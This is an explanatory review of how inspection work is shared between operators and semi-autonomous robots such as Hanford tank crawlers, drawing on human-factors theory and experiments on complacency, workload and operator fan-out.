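# Sharing inspection work between people and semi-autonomous robots, and its effect on operator oversight

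## How a person and a robot carry out an inspection

Inspection robots carry cameras and other sensors into places that people cannot easily or safely reach, such as the inside of a pipe, a tank of radioactive waste or the underside of a bridge. A semi-autonomous robot also does part of the work without continuous human control, such as following a planned route, holding a probe against a surface or marking suspected flaws in its data. The operator is the person who directs, monitors or checks the robot. Oversight is the operator's ability to notice when the robot is wrong and to correct or stop it in time. Giving work to a robot can spare people danger and tedium, but it also changes what the operator sees and practises, which can weaken oversight.

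Singh (2026), in *Your Full Guide to Robotic Infrastructure Inspection*, sorts inspection robots into three types. Aerial robots photograph bridges and dams quickly, but their flight times are short and wind can blur their images. Ground and climbing robots are slower and carry heavier sensors. Confined-space robots crawl or bend through pipes, including sewers only about 75 mm wide.

Inspection and maintenance robots are still a small part of the robot market. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports that close to 2,800 were sold in 2024, about 1.4% of all professional service robots. It gives a growth rate of 2,476%, which implies sales of only about 110 the year before. Part of that increase is probably due to a change in which manufacturers reported their sales. Shipments of all professional service robots rose by 24% in 2025, to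 almost 250,000 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

### One inspection from start to finish

The Hanford Site in Washington State, a former plutonium works, stores radioactive waste in 28 underground double-shell tanks. Each has an inner steel tank about 23 metres across, with a 76 cm gap between its wall and an outer steel liner. Every eight to ten years, a contractor uses ultrasound to check the inner tank's wall and welds for thinning, pits and cracks. This is a form of non-destructive testing (NDT), which checks a component for flaws without damaging it. *Hanford Double-Shell Tank Ultrasonic Test Examinations* (Boomer, Nelson and Pardini, 2015) describes the procedure.

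Research on industrial inspection commonly splits the work into five stages. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021) lists them as set up, present, search, decide and respond. A tank inspection is easier to follow in seven steps.

The first step is gaining access. At Hanford, a crew lowers a crawler into the gap through one of two vertical access pipes, each 61 cm wide. The crew uses the same two pipes in every cycle so that measurements are comparable. Inspectioneering's *Robotics for Internal In-Service Inspection of Hazardous Fluid Storage Tanks* (2021) explains that crews at fuel and chemical depots lower robots through an opening in the tank roof, often without emptying the tank. Robots can do some of this work themselves. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, one Hanford design uses a large crawler that clings to the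 tank wall and launches smaller ones into the cooling slots underneath. People still choose the entry point, rig the equipment and retrieve it. The tests in the department's *Hanford Under Tank Bottom Inspection Demonstration* (2020) included pulling a crawler out by its tether after a power loss.

Next the sensor has to reach the right spot and stay in contact with the steel. Magnetic wheels hold the Hanford wall crawler in place while it backs down the wall, and the crawler for the tank's underside has to press its probe upwards with 150 pounds of force. The robot supplies grip, force and steady movement, while the operator steers by camera. Southwest Research Institute's *Keeping Hazardous Waste in Its Place* describes a newer Hanford robot with six cameras for this purpose.

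Searching means covering the area where flaws might be, and at Hanford people decide most of that coverage in advance. The procedure calls for scanning four vertical strips of wall, each 38 cm wide, and about 6 metres of the weld that joins the wall to the curved plate below it. That works out to about 2% of the tank's circumference and 8% of the weld. Robots can now search far more. The firm Square Robot told Inspenet that its 256-element ultrasonic array can cover an entire tank bottom, though a person must still judge whether the planned coverage suits the tank.

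To detect a flaw, the instrument sends sound into the steel and picks up the echoes. A crack or void reflects most of the beam, and the echo appears as a trace on a screen. At Hanford, a technician reads the trace. Software can do the first reading instead. TWI's *Compact Robotics Platforms* describes a tank crawler with AI algorithms that detect corrosion and flaws. The Southwest Research Institute system divides the work between software, which turns the readings into colour maps, and an operator, who analyses them.

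Classifying is harder, because the echo alone does not show what caused it. At Hanford, a certified technician must interpret the echo, and technicians' interpretations differ. Boomer and colleagues report that field measurements before 2009 had a scatter of ±0.25 to ±0.38 mm, partly because technicians collected and interpreted the data differently. Later work reduced the scatter to about ±0.13 mm. Measurements of at least seven tanks seemed to show the steel thickening over ten years, although steel does not thicken. The more advanced automated systems can also sort defects by type, according to Cabour and colleagues.

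Someone then has to decide whether the finding means repairing the tank, watching it more closely or leaving it alone. Hanford reports any thinning of 10% or more and considers further action at 20%; for pits the figures are 25% and 50%. On a half-inch plate, 10% is 1.27 mm, so the older measurement scatter could amount to almost a third of the reporting limit. Software can easily compare a measurement with a limit, but a 2019 review cited by Cabour and colleagues found no automated system that supported the decision about what to do next. In aircraft engine inspection, which Cabour and colleagues study, inspectors weigh safety policy, local rules and know-how, and by one estimate up to half of the knowledge they use is not in any written procedure.

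The last step is recording the results, which robots do well because they can log a position with every reading. Good records let the next inspector return to the same flaw. In 2003 inspectors found a small area of incomplete fusion beside a weld in Tank AP-103, together with a gouge. A later crew examined both again and found that neither had changed in size.

### Who controls the robot

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses four categories of control. One is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot continuously from a distance. For example, an operator uses a video game controller to drive SPIINE, a two-by-six-inch pipe crawler from Sandia National Laboratories. MarineLink's *Crawling to the Rescue* (2026) reports that laboratory tests of SPIINE were successful and that trials at Hanford are still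 to come.

In shared control, the person and the robot both influence the same movement. The robot may intervene only to prevent harm, for instance by stopping at an obstacle while the operator is still pushing the stick forward. Or it may blend the operator's command with what it senses around it.

Under supervisory control, the person sets goals, monitors the robot as it carries out the task, and intervenes when needed. An operator might give a crawler a list of welds to inspect and watch its progress.

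The remaining category is traded control, in which the person and the robot take turns. Variable autonomy is one such design, in which either can request a change of control during the task. A crawler might follow a weld by itself and signal the operator for help when it loses track of the weld, and the operator might take over to look again at a suspicious spot. "Adjustable autonomy" and "mixed initiative" are closely related terms.

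These modes differ in how long the operator can look away. Crandall and colleagues define neglect time as the expected time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time a person needs to bring it back to peak performance. Together they give an upper limit, called fan-out, on the number of identical, independent robots that one person can manage:

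fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

If a crawler can run unattended for six minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can manage at most four crawlers. A teleoperated robot has almost no neglect time, so the limit is close to one. In inspection, the threshold for deciding when a robot needs attention matters a great deal, because a crawler can drive perfectly while its probe has lost contact with the steel. A threshold based only on driving would not detect this.

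### Four divisions of labour

Control modes describe who steers the robot but not who judges the inspection data, although some theories rank automation by level and stage across the whole task. Four divisions of labour cover most inspection arrangements.

1. **The robot positions the sensor and the person inspects.** In a 2022 test, Hanford crews directed a miniature magnetic rover more than 50 feet into the cooling slots beneath Tank AP-105. Engineers were then to use its video to assess the inner shell, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hanford Collaborates With Universities on Robots to Evaluate Tank Integrity* (2022). SPIINE follows the same pattern, since its first purpose is to give people a view inside the pipe.

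2. **The robot flags defects and the person confirms.** The TWI tank crawler fits here when a technician reviews what its software has marked. Colonoscopy offers a familiar version without a robot: the physician steers the camera by hand, software marks suspected polyps on the live video, and the physician decides about each one.

3. **The robot decides and the person handles exceptions.** The nearest recent example is ANYmal X, a four-legged robot for sites with explosive gases. Deliveries to customers, including the energy company Equinor, had begun by October 2026. MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026) describes a software platform that schedules autonomous rounds and passes findings to the plant's maintenance system. Whether this amounts to the robot deciding depends on the plant, which may have staff review every finding or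 only the alarms. Volume pushes towards alarms only. The manufacturer reports more than 120,000 inspections a month with its existing robots at just over 50 customers, or roughly 80 a day for each.

4. **Both inspect separately and somebody compares the results.** Nuclear power plants offer a precedent in their steam generators, which contain thousands of thin metal tubes. A remote manipulator feeds an eddy-current probe, which senses flaws through changes in electrical currents in the metal, into the tubes. Two parties analyse the signals independently, and a further analyst settles their disagreements. Software can take the place of one of the two parties.

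An assessment of how much an inspection system leaves to its operator needs to consider steering and judging separately, because either can be automated without the other. A robot may walk its route alone while a person makes every judgement, or a person may steer a camera by hand while software flags defects.

### Missed flaws and false calls

An inspection can miss a real flaw or report one that doesn't exist, which is known as a false call. A false call can lead to a needless repair or, in medicine, to the removal of healthy tissue. Missing a flaw can be worse. In 2012 one of Hanford's double-shell tanks leaked, probably because of a defect and later corrosion in its floor. According to the Southwest Research Institute, the inspection technology of the time could not have found that defect before the leak.

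The balance between missed flaws and false alarms depends on how rare flaws are. Cabour and colleagues cite automated systems that detect up to 98% of defects with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Suppose such a system examines 10,000 sections of weld, 100 of which have a flaw. It finds 98 of the flaws but also flags 198 of the 9,900 sound sections, so about two flags in three are wrong. If only 10 sections have a flaw, about 95% of the flags are wrong. In both cases, the person checking the flags will mostly be rejecting them.

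Probability of detection is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Engineers estimate it by having inspectors examine test pieces with known flaws, and then fit a curve to the results. One common form is

POD(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln a))

where *a* is the size of the flaw, and α and β come from the fit. The curve rises from near zero for tiny flaws towards one for large ones. Engineers often quote the size at which it reaches 90%. The figure belongs to the whole arrangement of sensor, procedure and person, and it holds only where the sensor has been. A 90% chance of detection is no help with a crack outside the scanned strip.

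How software and a technician divide the work affects how many flaws they find, even with the same sensor. Suppose the software finds 90% of flaws of a certain size, and the technician recognises 90% of the flaws they examine. If the technician checks only the places the software has marked, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the flaws are found and confirmed. If the two inspect separately and a finding from either counts, the share is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99%. Separate inspection also produces more false calls, because it keeps those from both, whereas checking the software's marks removes some. The 99% figure holds only if the two miss flaws independently. A faint crack may be hard for both to detect, and a technician who has already seen the software's answer is no longer inspecting independently.

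### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales that people fill in after a task.

| Scale | What the person rates | Example from a tank inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task took | Telling a crack from the normal echo of a weld |
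| Physical demand | How much bodily effort it took | Handling a heavy tether |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | Finishing a scan before the crew's shift ends |
| Performance | How well the person thinks they did, with a high score for failure | Doubting that the scan covered the whole weld |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work for that result | Keeping the probe in contact on rough steel |
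| Frustration | How irritated or discouraged the person felt | Losing the video picture again and again |

Each scale runs from 0 to 100. In the original version, the person also picks which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers use the plain average of the ratings instead. Both versions measure how the work felt, so an operator who has stopped checking may well report a low workload.

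Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, the driver of a pipe crawler needs to know that the cable has passed three bends, that each bend adds to the force needed to drag it, and that the crawler may stall at the next one. A driver who knows only the crawler's position knows part of what is happening, but not what it means or what is likely to happen next.

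### Three attention problems and the loss of skill

Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less than its risk of failure warrants, so that the operator misses failures or notices them late. For example, an operator answering messages while a crawler scans a weld might not see that the probe came off the steel for two metres. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes the core of the problem as attention shifting from the automated task to work the person must do by hand. This shift can be sensible when the machine is reliable, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Some researchers compare how often the operator checked with how often the risk called for checking.

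Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other information contradicts that output. It can happen while the operator is looking straight at the screen. For example, the software labels an echo as harmless weld geometry, and the operator accepts the label even though the trace looks like a crack. Looking at the screen more often would not help, because the problem is that the operator gives the machine's answer too much weight. The literature does not fully separate automation bias from complacency, and Merritt and colleagues count some cases of overreliance on a flawed system as complacency.

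Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. A technician who knows that software will also read a scan might skim it, even without seeing the software's result. Loafing is a particular danger when the person and the machine inspect separately, because the benefit of a second inspection depends on both inspections being done properly. To distinguish loafing from the other two, researchers need to compare how the same person performs when sharing the task and when working alone.

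Skill fade, which the medical literature calls deskilling, is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It builds up over months or years and can affect even a fully attentive operator. A technician who has long done nothing but confirm the software's marks may become worse at finding a crack in an unmarked trace. It may be that nobody notices this decline until the software fails and the technician has to take over by hand, a switch researchers call return to manual.

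## Theories of how to divide the work

Psychologists and engineers have argued since the 1950s about which parts of a job to give to a machine. Their theories come mostly from aviation, chemical plants and undersea vehicles, and differ on what helps a person catch a machine's mistakes. Tank inspection is a useful case for comparing these theories because it combines steady physical work, long searches and difficult judgements.

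### Fitts's list and Jordan's objection

In 1951 ten American psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the design of future air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed eleven differences between people and the machines of the day, now known as the Fitts list.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
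|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying large forces smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then wiping it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what matters | Deduction and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

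A designer who followed the list literally would give each task to the person or the robot, whichever does it better. At Hanford, the crawler would hold the probe against the steel and repeat the same strips in every cycle, while the technician would recognise a crack among the echoes of a weld and decide what to do about a snagged tether. This is the first of the four divisions of labour, in which the robot positions the sensor and the person inspects.

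Fitts and colleagues cautioned that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. Software can now recognise patterns in ultrasonic data, so a designer who applied the list today would also give the software much of the detection. The technician would then mostly watch the software work. Fitts and colleagues considered four roles for people in a future system, from none at all to doing most of the critical tasks with better displays. They advised strongly against having a person monitor an automatic system, which they called "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert. They also warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand.

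They advised giving people active, interesting tasks and having machines monitor people. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. An inspection instrument could likewise keep an operator from closing a scan while part of a strip has no usable echo.

The 1951 report implies that operators who take part in the work will notice failures that passive monitors miss. Fitts and colleagues called this a hypothesis and suggested testing it in power plants and at military lookout posts. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if people who only watched a reliable machine caught its rare failures as often as people who shared the work. The report's list also assumes that a designer can assign tasks one at a time, which is wrong if giving one task to a machine makes the person worse at another. In 1962, Fitts called the list trivial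 and somewhat misleading.

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all. He accepted the facts in lists of what each does better. But he argued that to make the comparison, an engineer has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms, and an engineer who can describe a task that exactly can usually build a machine to do it better. The comparison would therefore always lead to removing the person. Jordan thought people and machines complement each other, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

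The second look at the flaw in Hanford's Tank AP-103 fits Jordan's view quite well, since it needed both exact position records and somebody who could interpret the echoes. It makes little sense to ask whether people or machines are "better at" following a flaw over the years. On his view, oversight should be strongest where each side makes up for the other's weakness, such as when software flags a strip the technician skipped and the technician overrules the software at an oddly shaped weld. There would be little reason to design for complementarity if people and machines caught just as many errors working on separate parts without helping each other. In practice, the idea does not help an engineer decide whether to automate the reading of echoes.

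Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, agree with Jordan and go further. They argue that designers treat people as unreliable components, although systems mostly work because people adjust to conditions designers never imagined. They are a little unfair to Fitts, attributing to him a complaint that engineers had perfected machines and hardly tried to improve the worker. Morris Viteles quotes those words from an early nineteenth-century textbook in his foreword to the 1951 report, and goes on to favour fitting machines to people.

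### Ten levels of automation

The Fitts list assigns each task to either a person or a machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), needed a compromise for undersea work, because divers were reaching their depth limits and nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off underwater jobs alone. T. L. Brooks, who was writing a thesis in the same laboratory, was developing one. With his system, an operator could record the movements for unscrewing a nut, let the computer repeat them, and take over again by pulling on the control stick.

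In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The table applies them to a crawler that may need to go back and rescan a doubtful weld.

| Level | What the computer does | The doubtful weld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has fully planned | The technician picks the weld and the path |
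| 2 | Helps to find the options | Software lists the welds with weak echoes |
| 3 | Also suggests one option | Software recommends one weld from the list |
| 4 | Chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Software plans the rescan, and the technician decides whether to drive it |
| 5 | Carries out its choice if the person approves | The crawler waits for a yes |
| 6 | Announces its choice early enough for the person to stop it | The crawler starts in 60 seconds unless the technician objects |
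| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it | The technician gets a message afterwards |
| 8 | Reports only if asked | The rescan is in a log |
| 9 | Reports only if its program calls for a report | The technician hears only if the reading has changed |
| 10 | Also determines whether to do the job at all | The crawler may skip the weld without telling anyone |

The scale is useful here because it separates three opportunities for oversight that a design can remove. Up to level 5, no action happens unless the person takes or approves it. At level 6 the person can still prevent an action, and at level 7 the person finds out about it only afterwards. If the scale measures oversight, operators should catch fewer errors as the level rises.

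The relationship may not be so regular. An operator who approves every request at level 5 may check less carefully than one who gets an occasional warning at level 6. The scale records who has authority over an action, but not whether the person has the information or time to use it. It also assumes that people lose control as the computer does more, but a robot that holds its own position may give a technician more control over where to look. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

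### Four stages of a task

A single number for the level of automation does not show which part of a task the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set a different level of automation at each stage. The degree of automation is how much of the work across all four stages the machine does.

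In inspection, acquisition means getting the sensor into place and collecting readings. Analysis means working out what the readings show. Choice means deciding what to report or do about the findings, and action may mean filing a result, ordering a repair or sending the robot back. The four divisions of labour are then roughly as follows.

| Division of labour | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
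|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot positions the sensor and the person inspects | Medium to high | Low | Low | Low |
| The robot flags defects and the person confirms | High with a robot, low in colonoscopy | High | Low to medium | Low |
| The robot decides and the person handles exceptions | High | High | High | High |
| Both inspect separately and the results are compared | Usually high | High for one reading, low for the other | Low if a person settles disagreements | Low |

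The model does not fit separate inspection well because it describes a single chain from sensing to action, while separate inspection involves two parallel analyses. Rating the arrangement as "medium" automation on average would be inaccurate.

Flagging causes a different problem, because a mark on a screen can belong to two stages. Software that draws a box around a suspected polyp formally only analyses the image and leaves the decision to the physician, but the box also influences where the physician looks. A designer who counts the box as analysis alone may underestimate how much of the decision has moved to the machine.

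Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each arrangement first by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Under their model, automating the later stages is likely to be riskier for oversight than automating the early ones. For example, a technician who reads the traces from a self-driving crawler forms an opinion about the steel, but one who receives only a list of repairs has nothing to compare it with. If operators caught faulty decisions equally well in both cases, separating the stages would add little to the ten levels of automation. A later meta-analysis of degree of automation tested a version of the model's prediction using laboratory studies.

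### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators of process plants, where automatic controllers do the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argues in four main steps that automating such work can enlarge the problems with the operator that it was meant to remove.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones they could not think how to automate. These remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for the operator doing them. They are also likely to be hard, because the easy ones have been automated. In a tank inspection, for example, the software would handle the clear echoes, leaving the technician to interpret the confusing ones near welds.

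The next step in the argument is that physical skills and knowledge fade without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore handle the plant like a beginner. People also build up knowledge mainly by using it and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge noted a worry that early automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Long-term studies of skill before and after automation can test this step directly.

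The operator then has to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must step in at once doesn't have time to do this.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it impossible for operators to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have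 no good standard for judging those decisions. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Not all of this applies to inspection. A plant can run out of control in seconds, but a crew can usually stop a crawler and think. Bainbridge made a similar distinction between processes that can be shut down cheaply and those that cannot, such as an aircraft in flight. Recorded scans also let a technician check the software later without time pressure, which weakens the claim that checking is impossible.

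Inspection is also harder than running a plant because even regular practice gives poor feedback. A plant operator who makes a bad adjustment soon sees the temperature drift, but a technician who misses a crack may not find out for years. Monitoring the software is difficult too. In the earlier example of 10,000 weld sections, the software flagged 296 and missed two flaws among the other 9,704. Checking the flagged sections is manageable, but to find the two missed flaws the technician would have to inspect nearly everything again, repeating the work that the company bought the software to avoid.

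If Bainbridge is right, oversight should be poor where the machine is reliable, the person rarely does the task and failures are hard to see. Evidence that long-term monitors keep their skill and notice rare failures as well as manual operators do would undermine her argument. Evidence that brief, cheap practice is enough to prevent losses in skill and detection would undermine at least her conclusion about training costs. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical.

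### The substitution critique

Bainbridge still took the division of tasks as given and asked how it affected the operator. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected this way of dividing tasks. (MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) They argued that such methods assume a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought it more useful to ask how people and automation can get along.

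Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of hospitals that had introduced new equipment to monitor patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors and arrange the readings on one screen. They came to call this the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up again each time. The equipment did its part of the monitoring but also created a set-up job that its designers had not planned.

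Something similar could happen when software starts turning ultrasonic readings into colour maps. The technician would no longer look at every trace but would take on new work, such as choosing the threshold for a red patch, learning which welds the software wrongly marks, and explaining to the tank's owner why a red patch is harmless. A technician who is good at reading traces might not be good at these tasks.

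The earlier estimate that 81% of flaws would be found and confirmed depends on the technician still recognising 90% of flaws once the software has marked the places to look. Dekker and Woods's critique implies that this rate may not hold. The technician might do better, because the marks direct attention to faint echoes, or worse, because most marks are false and rejecting them becomes a habit. An experiment can test this by measuring the technician alone, the software alone and the two together. If the joint result could regularly be predicted from the separate ones, the critique would be much weaker.

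The critique's claim that automation transforms work is weak on its own because it fits almost any result. It can be tested only if someone specifies in advance what will change and in which direction. Engineers also can't avoid the question that Dekker and Woods want to replace, since someone still has to decide whether the crawler will steer itself.

### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues try to turn the idea of people and robots working together into a method engineers can use. They begin with capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or robot needs to do an activity competently alone. A person or robot that lacks part of this capacity is dependent in that activity. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage these dependencies in a joint activity.

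A dependency is hard if the work cannot go on without meeting it, and soft if meeting it only makes the work go better. In a tank inspection, a crawler that cannot interpret an echo has a hard dependency on the technician. The technician has a soft dependency on the crawler for a message that the echo is getting weaker, because the technician might manage without the message but would do better with it. The Fitts list leaves out soft dependencies because it assigns each task to either the person or the machine.

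Meeting one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues use the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog helps the person find the way, but the person now has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a crawler reaches steel that the technician cannot, but the technician then needs to know exactly where it is, whether its probe is touching the steel and how much tether is out.

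Johnson and colleagues look for three properties in a design. Observability means each side can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. Directability means each can influence what the other does. For the crawler, the design might include a continuous display of probe contact, a planned path on the map and a simple command to go back two metres.

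Here the theory departs most clearly from the ten levels. Two crawlers could both be at level 7, doing the whole scan and reporting afterwards. If one reports only "scan complete" and the other also shows where contact was poor, coactive design implies that the second operator will catch more errors. If both operators caught the same number of errors, that would be evidence against the theory. An operator can still miss an observable fault, because the contact display helps only if the operator looks at it, and each additional display competes for attention. Bainbridge's point about dull monitoring therefore still applies to a well-designed interface.

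The 2014 article's main demonstration of the method comes from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries controlled simulated disaster robots in three tasks. A contest can show that a design works under pressure, but it is weaker evidence about why it works, because the teams differed in their software, skill and practice as well as in how they designed the cooperation.

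### How many robots one person can manage

All of these theories can describe one person working with one robot. A company that wants one operator to run several robots also needs to know how much of the operator's time they will take in total. The fan-out formula introduced earlier follows from a simple time budget.

Suppose each crawler has a neglect time (NT) of 8 minutes and an interaction time (IT) of 2 minutes. One cycle lasts 10 minutes and takes up 2 minutes of the operator's time. In 10 minutes the operator has room for 10 ÷ 2 = 5 such visits, and so for five crawlers. In general, the visits to N crawlers must fit into one cycle:

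N × IT ≤ NT + IT

Dividing by IT gives the formula:

N ≤ 1 + NT ÷ IT

The 1 stands for the crawler the operator is attending to. The ratio, here 4, is the number of other crawlers that can run unattended in the meantime.

Five is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator switches between crawlers instantly. In practice, someone returning to a crawler after 8 minutes has lost situation awareness and must work out where it is and why it stopped. If that takes 1 minute (S) and the crawler stands still in the meantime, each visit lasts 3 minutes:

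N ≤ 1 + NT ÷ (IT + S) = 1 + 8 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7

The operator can now manage three crawlers.

The formula also assumes that crawlers need help one at a time, on a perfect schedule. Real crawlers get stuck at irregular times, and two may need help at once. If running times and visit lengths vary randomly, following exponential distributions, and the operator helps crawlers in the order they stop, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before each visit.

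| Crawlers | Average wait with 2-minute visits | Average wait with 3-minute visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 3 | 0.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 4 | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 5 | 2.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

With five crawlers and 2-minute visits, each crawler spends about a fifth of its time waiting for the operator. To keep the average wait under a minute, the operator can handle at most three crawlers, or two if the operator also needs a minute to catch up at each visit.

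Even these figures leave out most of what oversight requires, because they include only the visits a crawler needs to keep going. The operator also has to check crawlers that seem fine, to catch a probe that has come off the steel. A 30-second check of each crawler per cycle, made while it keeps running, raises the operator's time per crawler from 2 to 2.5 minutes and lowers the original limit from five crawlers to four. A company that staffs for the full fan-out leaves no time for these checks.

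An experiment with simulated robots gives some idea of how people cope near the limit. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, had 16 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight robots through an unfamiliar building. The operators had 8 minutes to collect as many of 22 objects as they could and get every robot out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, which stood in for interpreting a camera image. The task was search and rescue, so the numbers do not transfer to tank crawlers.

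Teams collected the most objects with about six robots, but the number of robots left behind rose steadily with team size. Performance was best with four to six robots once the lost robots were subtracted. Counting only the objects would have hidden the additional losses in going from four robots to six. An inspection company that counts only the metres scanned could similarly miss a decline in oversight.

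Operators with eight robots could have left some idle, and three did. Most sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get them out. Crandall and colleagues also built a model that calculated which robot the operator should attend to next. It included the time operators take to choose a robot, which the simple fan-out formula omits. After testing it with operators, they concluded that such a model should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it, because small changes in the situation could make its predictions wrong.

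## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation and taking over from it

Most laboratory experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors use computer simulations of flying or air traffic control. The participants are usually students, who learn the task quickly and then work with automation that experimenters have programmed to fail occasionally. Few of the tasks involve a robot or an inspection. The experiments are still relevant because they test the theories' predictions that people monitor a reliable machine poorly and that the more work a machine does, the worse people cope when it fails.

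### The 1993 complacency experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Each participant did a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while automation was meant to detect malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The automation missed some malfunctions, which the participant then had to notice and respond to.

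The experimenters varied the automation's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those using automation whose reliability changed. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people detected over 70% of malfunctions when they did the same monitoring by hand alongside the other tasks. Their detection rate dropped substantially once the automation took over.

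The groups differed in whether the machine's reliability changed, not simply in how high it was, so the result is not only about very reliable machines. People may have no reason to look again at a machine that misses a steady share of malfunctions, even if that share is large. The level of reliability also matters. Merritt and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

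Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also tested people who had nothing to do except monitor. These participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. A 1989 experiment with a simulated air traffic display had not shown the expected loss of alertness and detection when a computer helped people to monitor, possibly for the same reason. The problem seems to arise when other work competes for attention. A crawler operator who only watches the probe's contact display may do well, while one who also steers a second crawler and fills in the log may not.

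This does not refute Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. The 1993 sessions lasted only 30 minutes each, and a simulation that fails often enough to produce usable data is not uneventful.

In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

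### Missing a failure and monitoring too little

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything all the time, so even one who monitors perfectly will miss some brief or rare failures. In their view, operators are complacent only if they check less often than they should.

A simple model shows how often that might be. Suppose each check takes *c* seconds of attention, failures occur at a rate of λ per second, and each second of undetected failure costs as much as *k* seconds of attention. If the operator checks every *T* seconds, a failure lasts *T*/2 seconds on average before the next check. The average cost per second is then

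cost = c/T + λkT/2

The first term falls as checks become rarer, and the second rises. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ λk)

Suppose a glance at a crawler's contact display takes 1 second, the probe comes off the steel once an hour, and losing a second of data is as bad as spending 2 seconds of attention. The best interval between glances is then √(2 × 3,600 ÷ 2) = 60 seconds. If the probe comes off once every four hours, the best interval doubles to 120 seconds.

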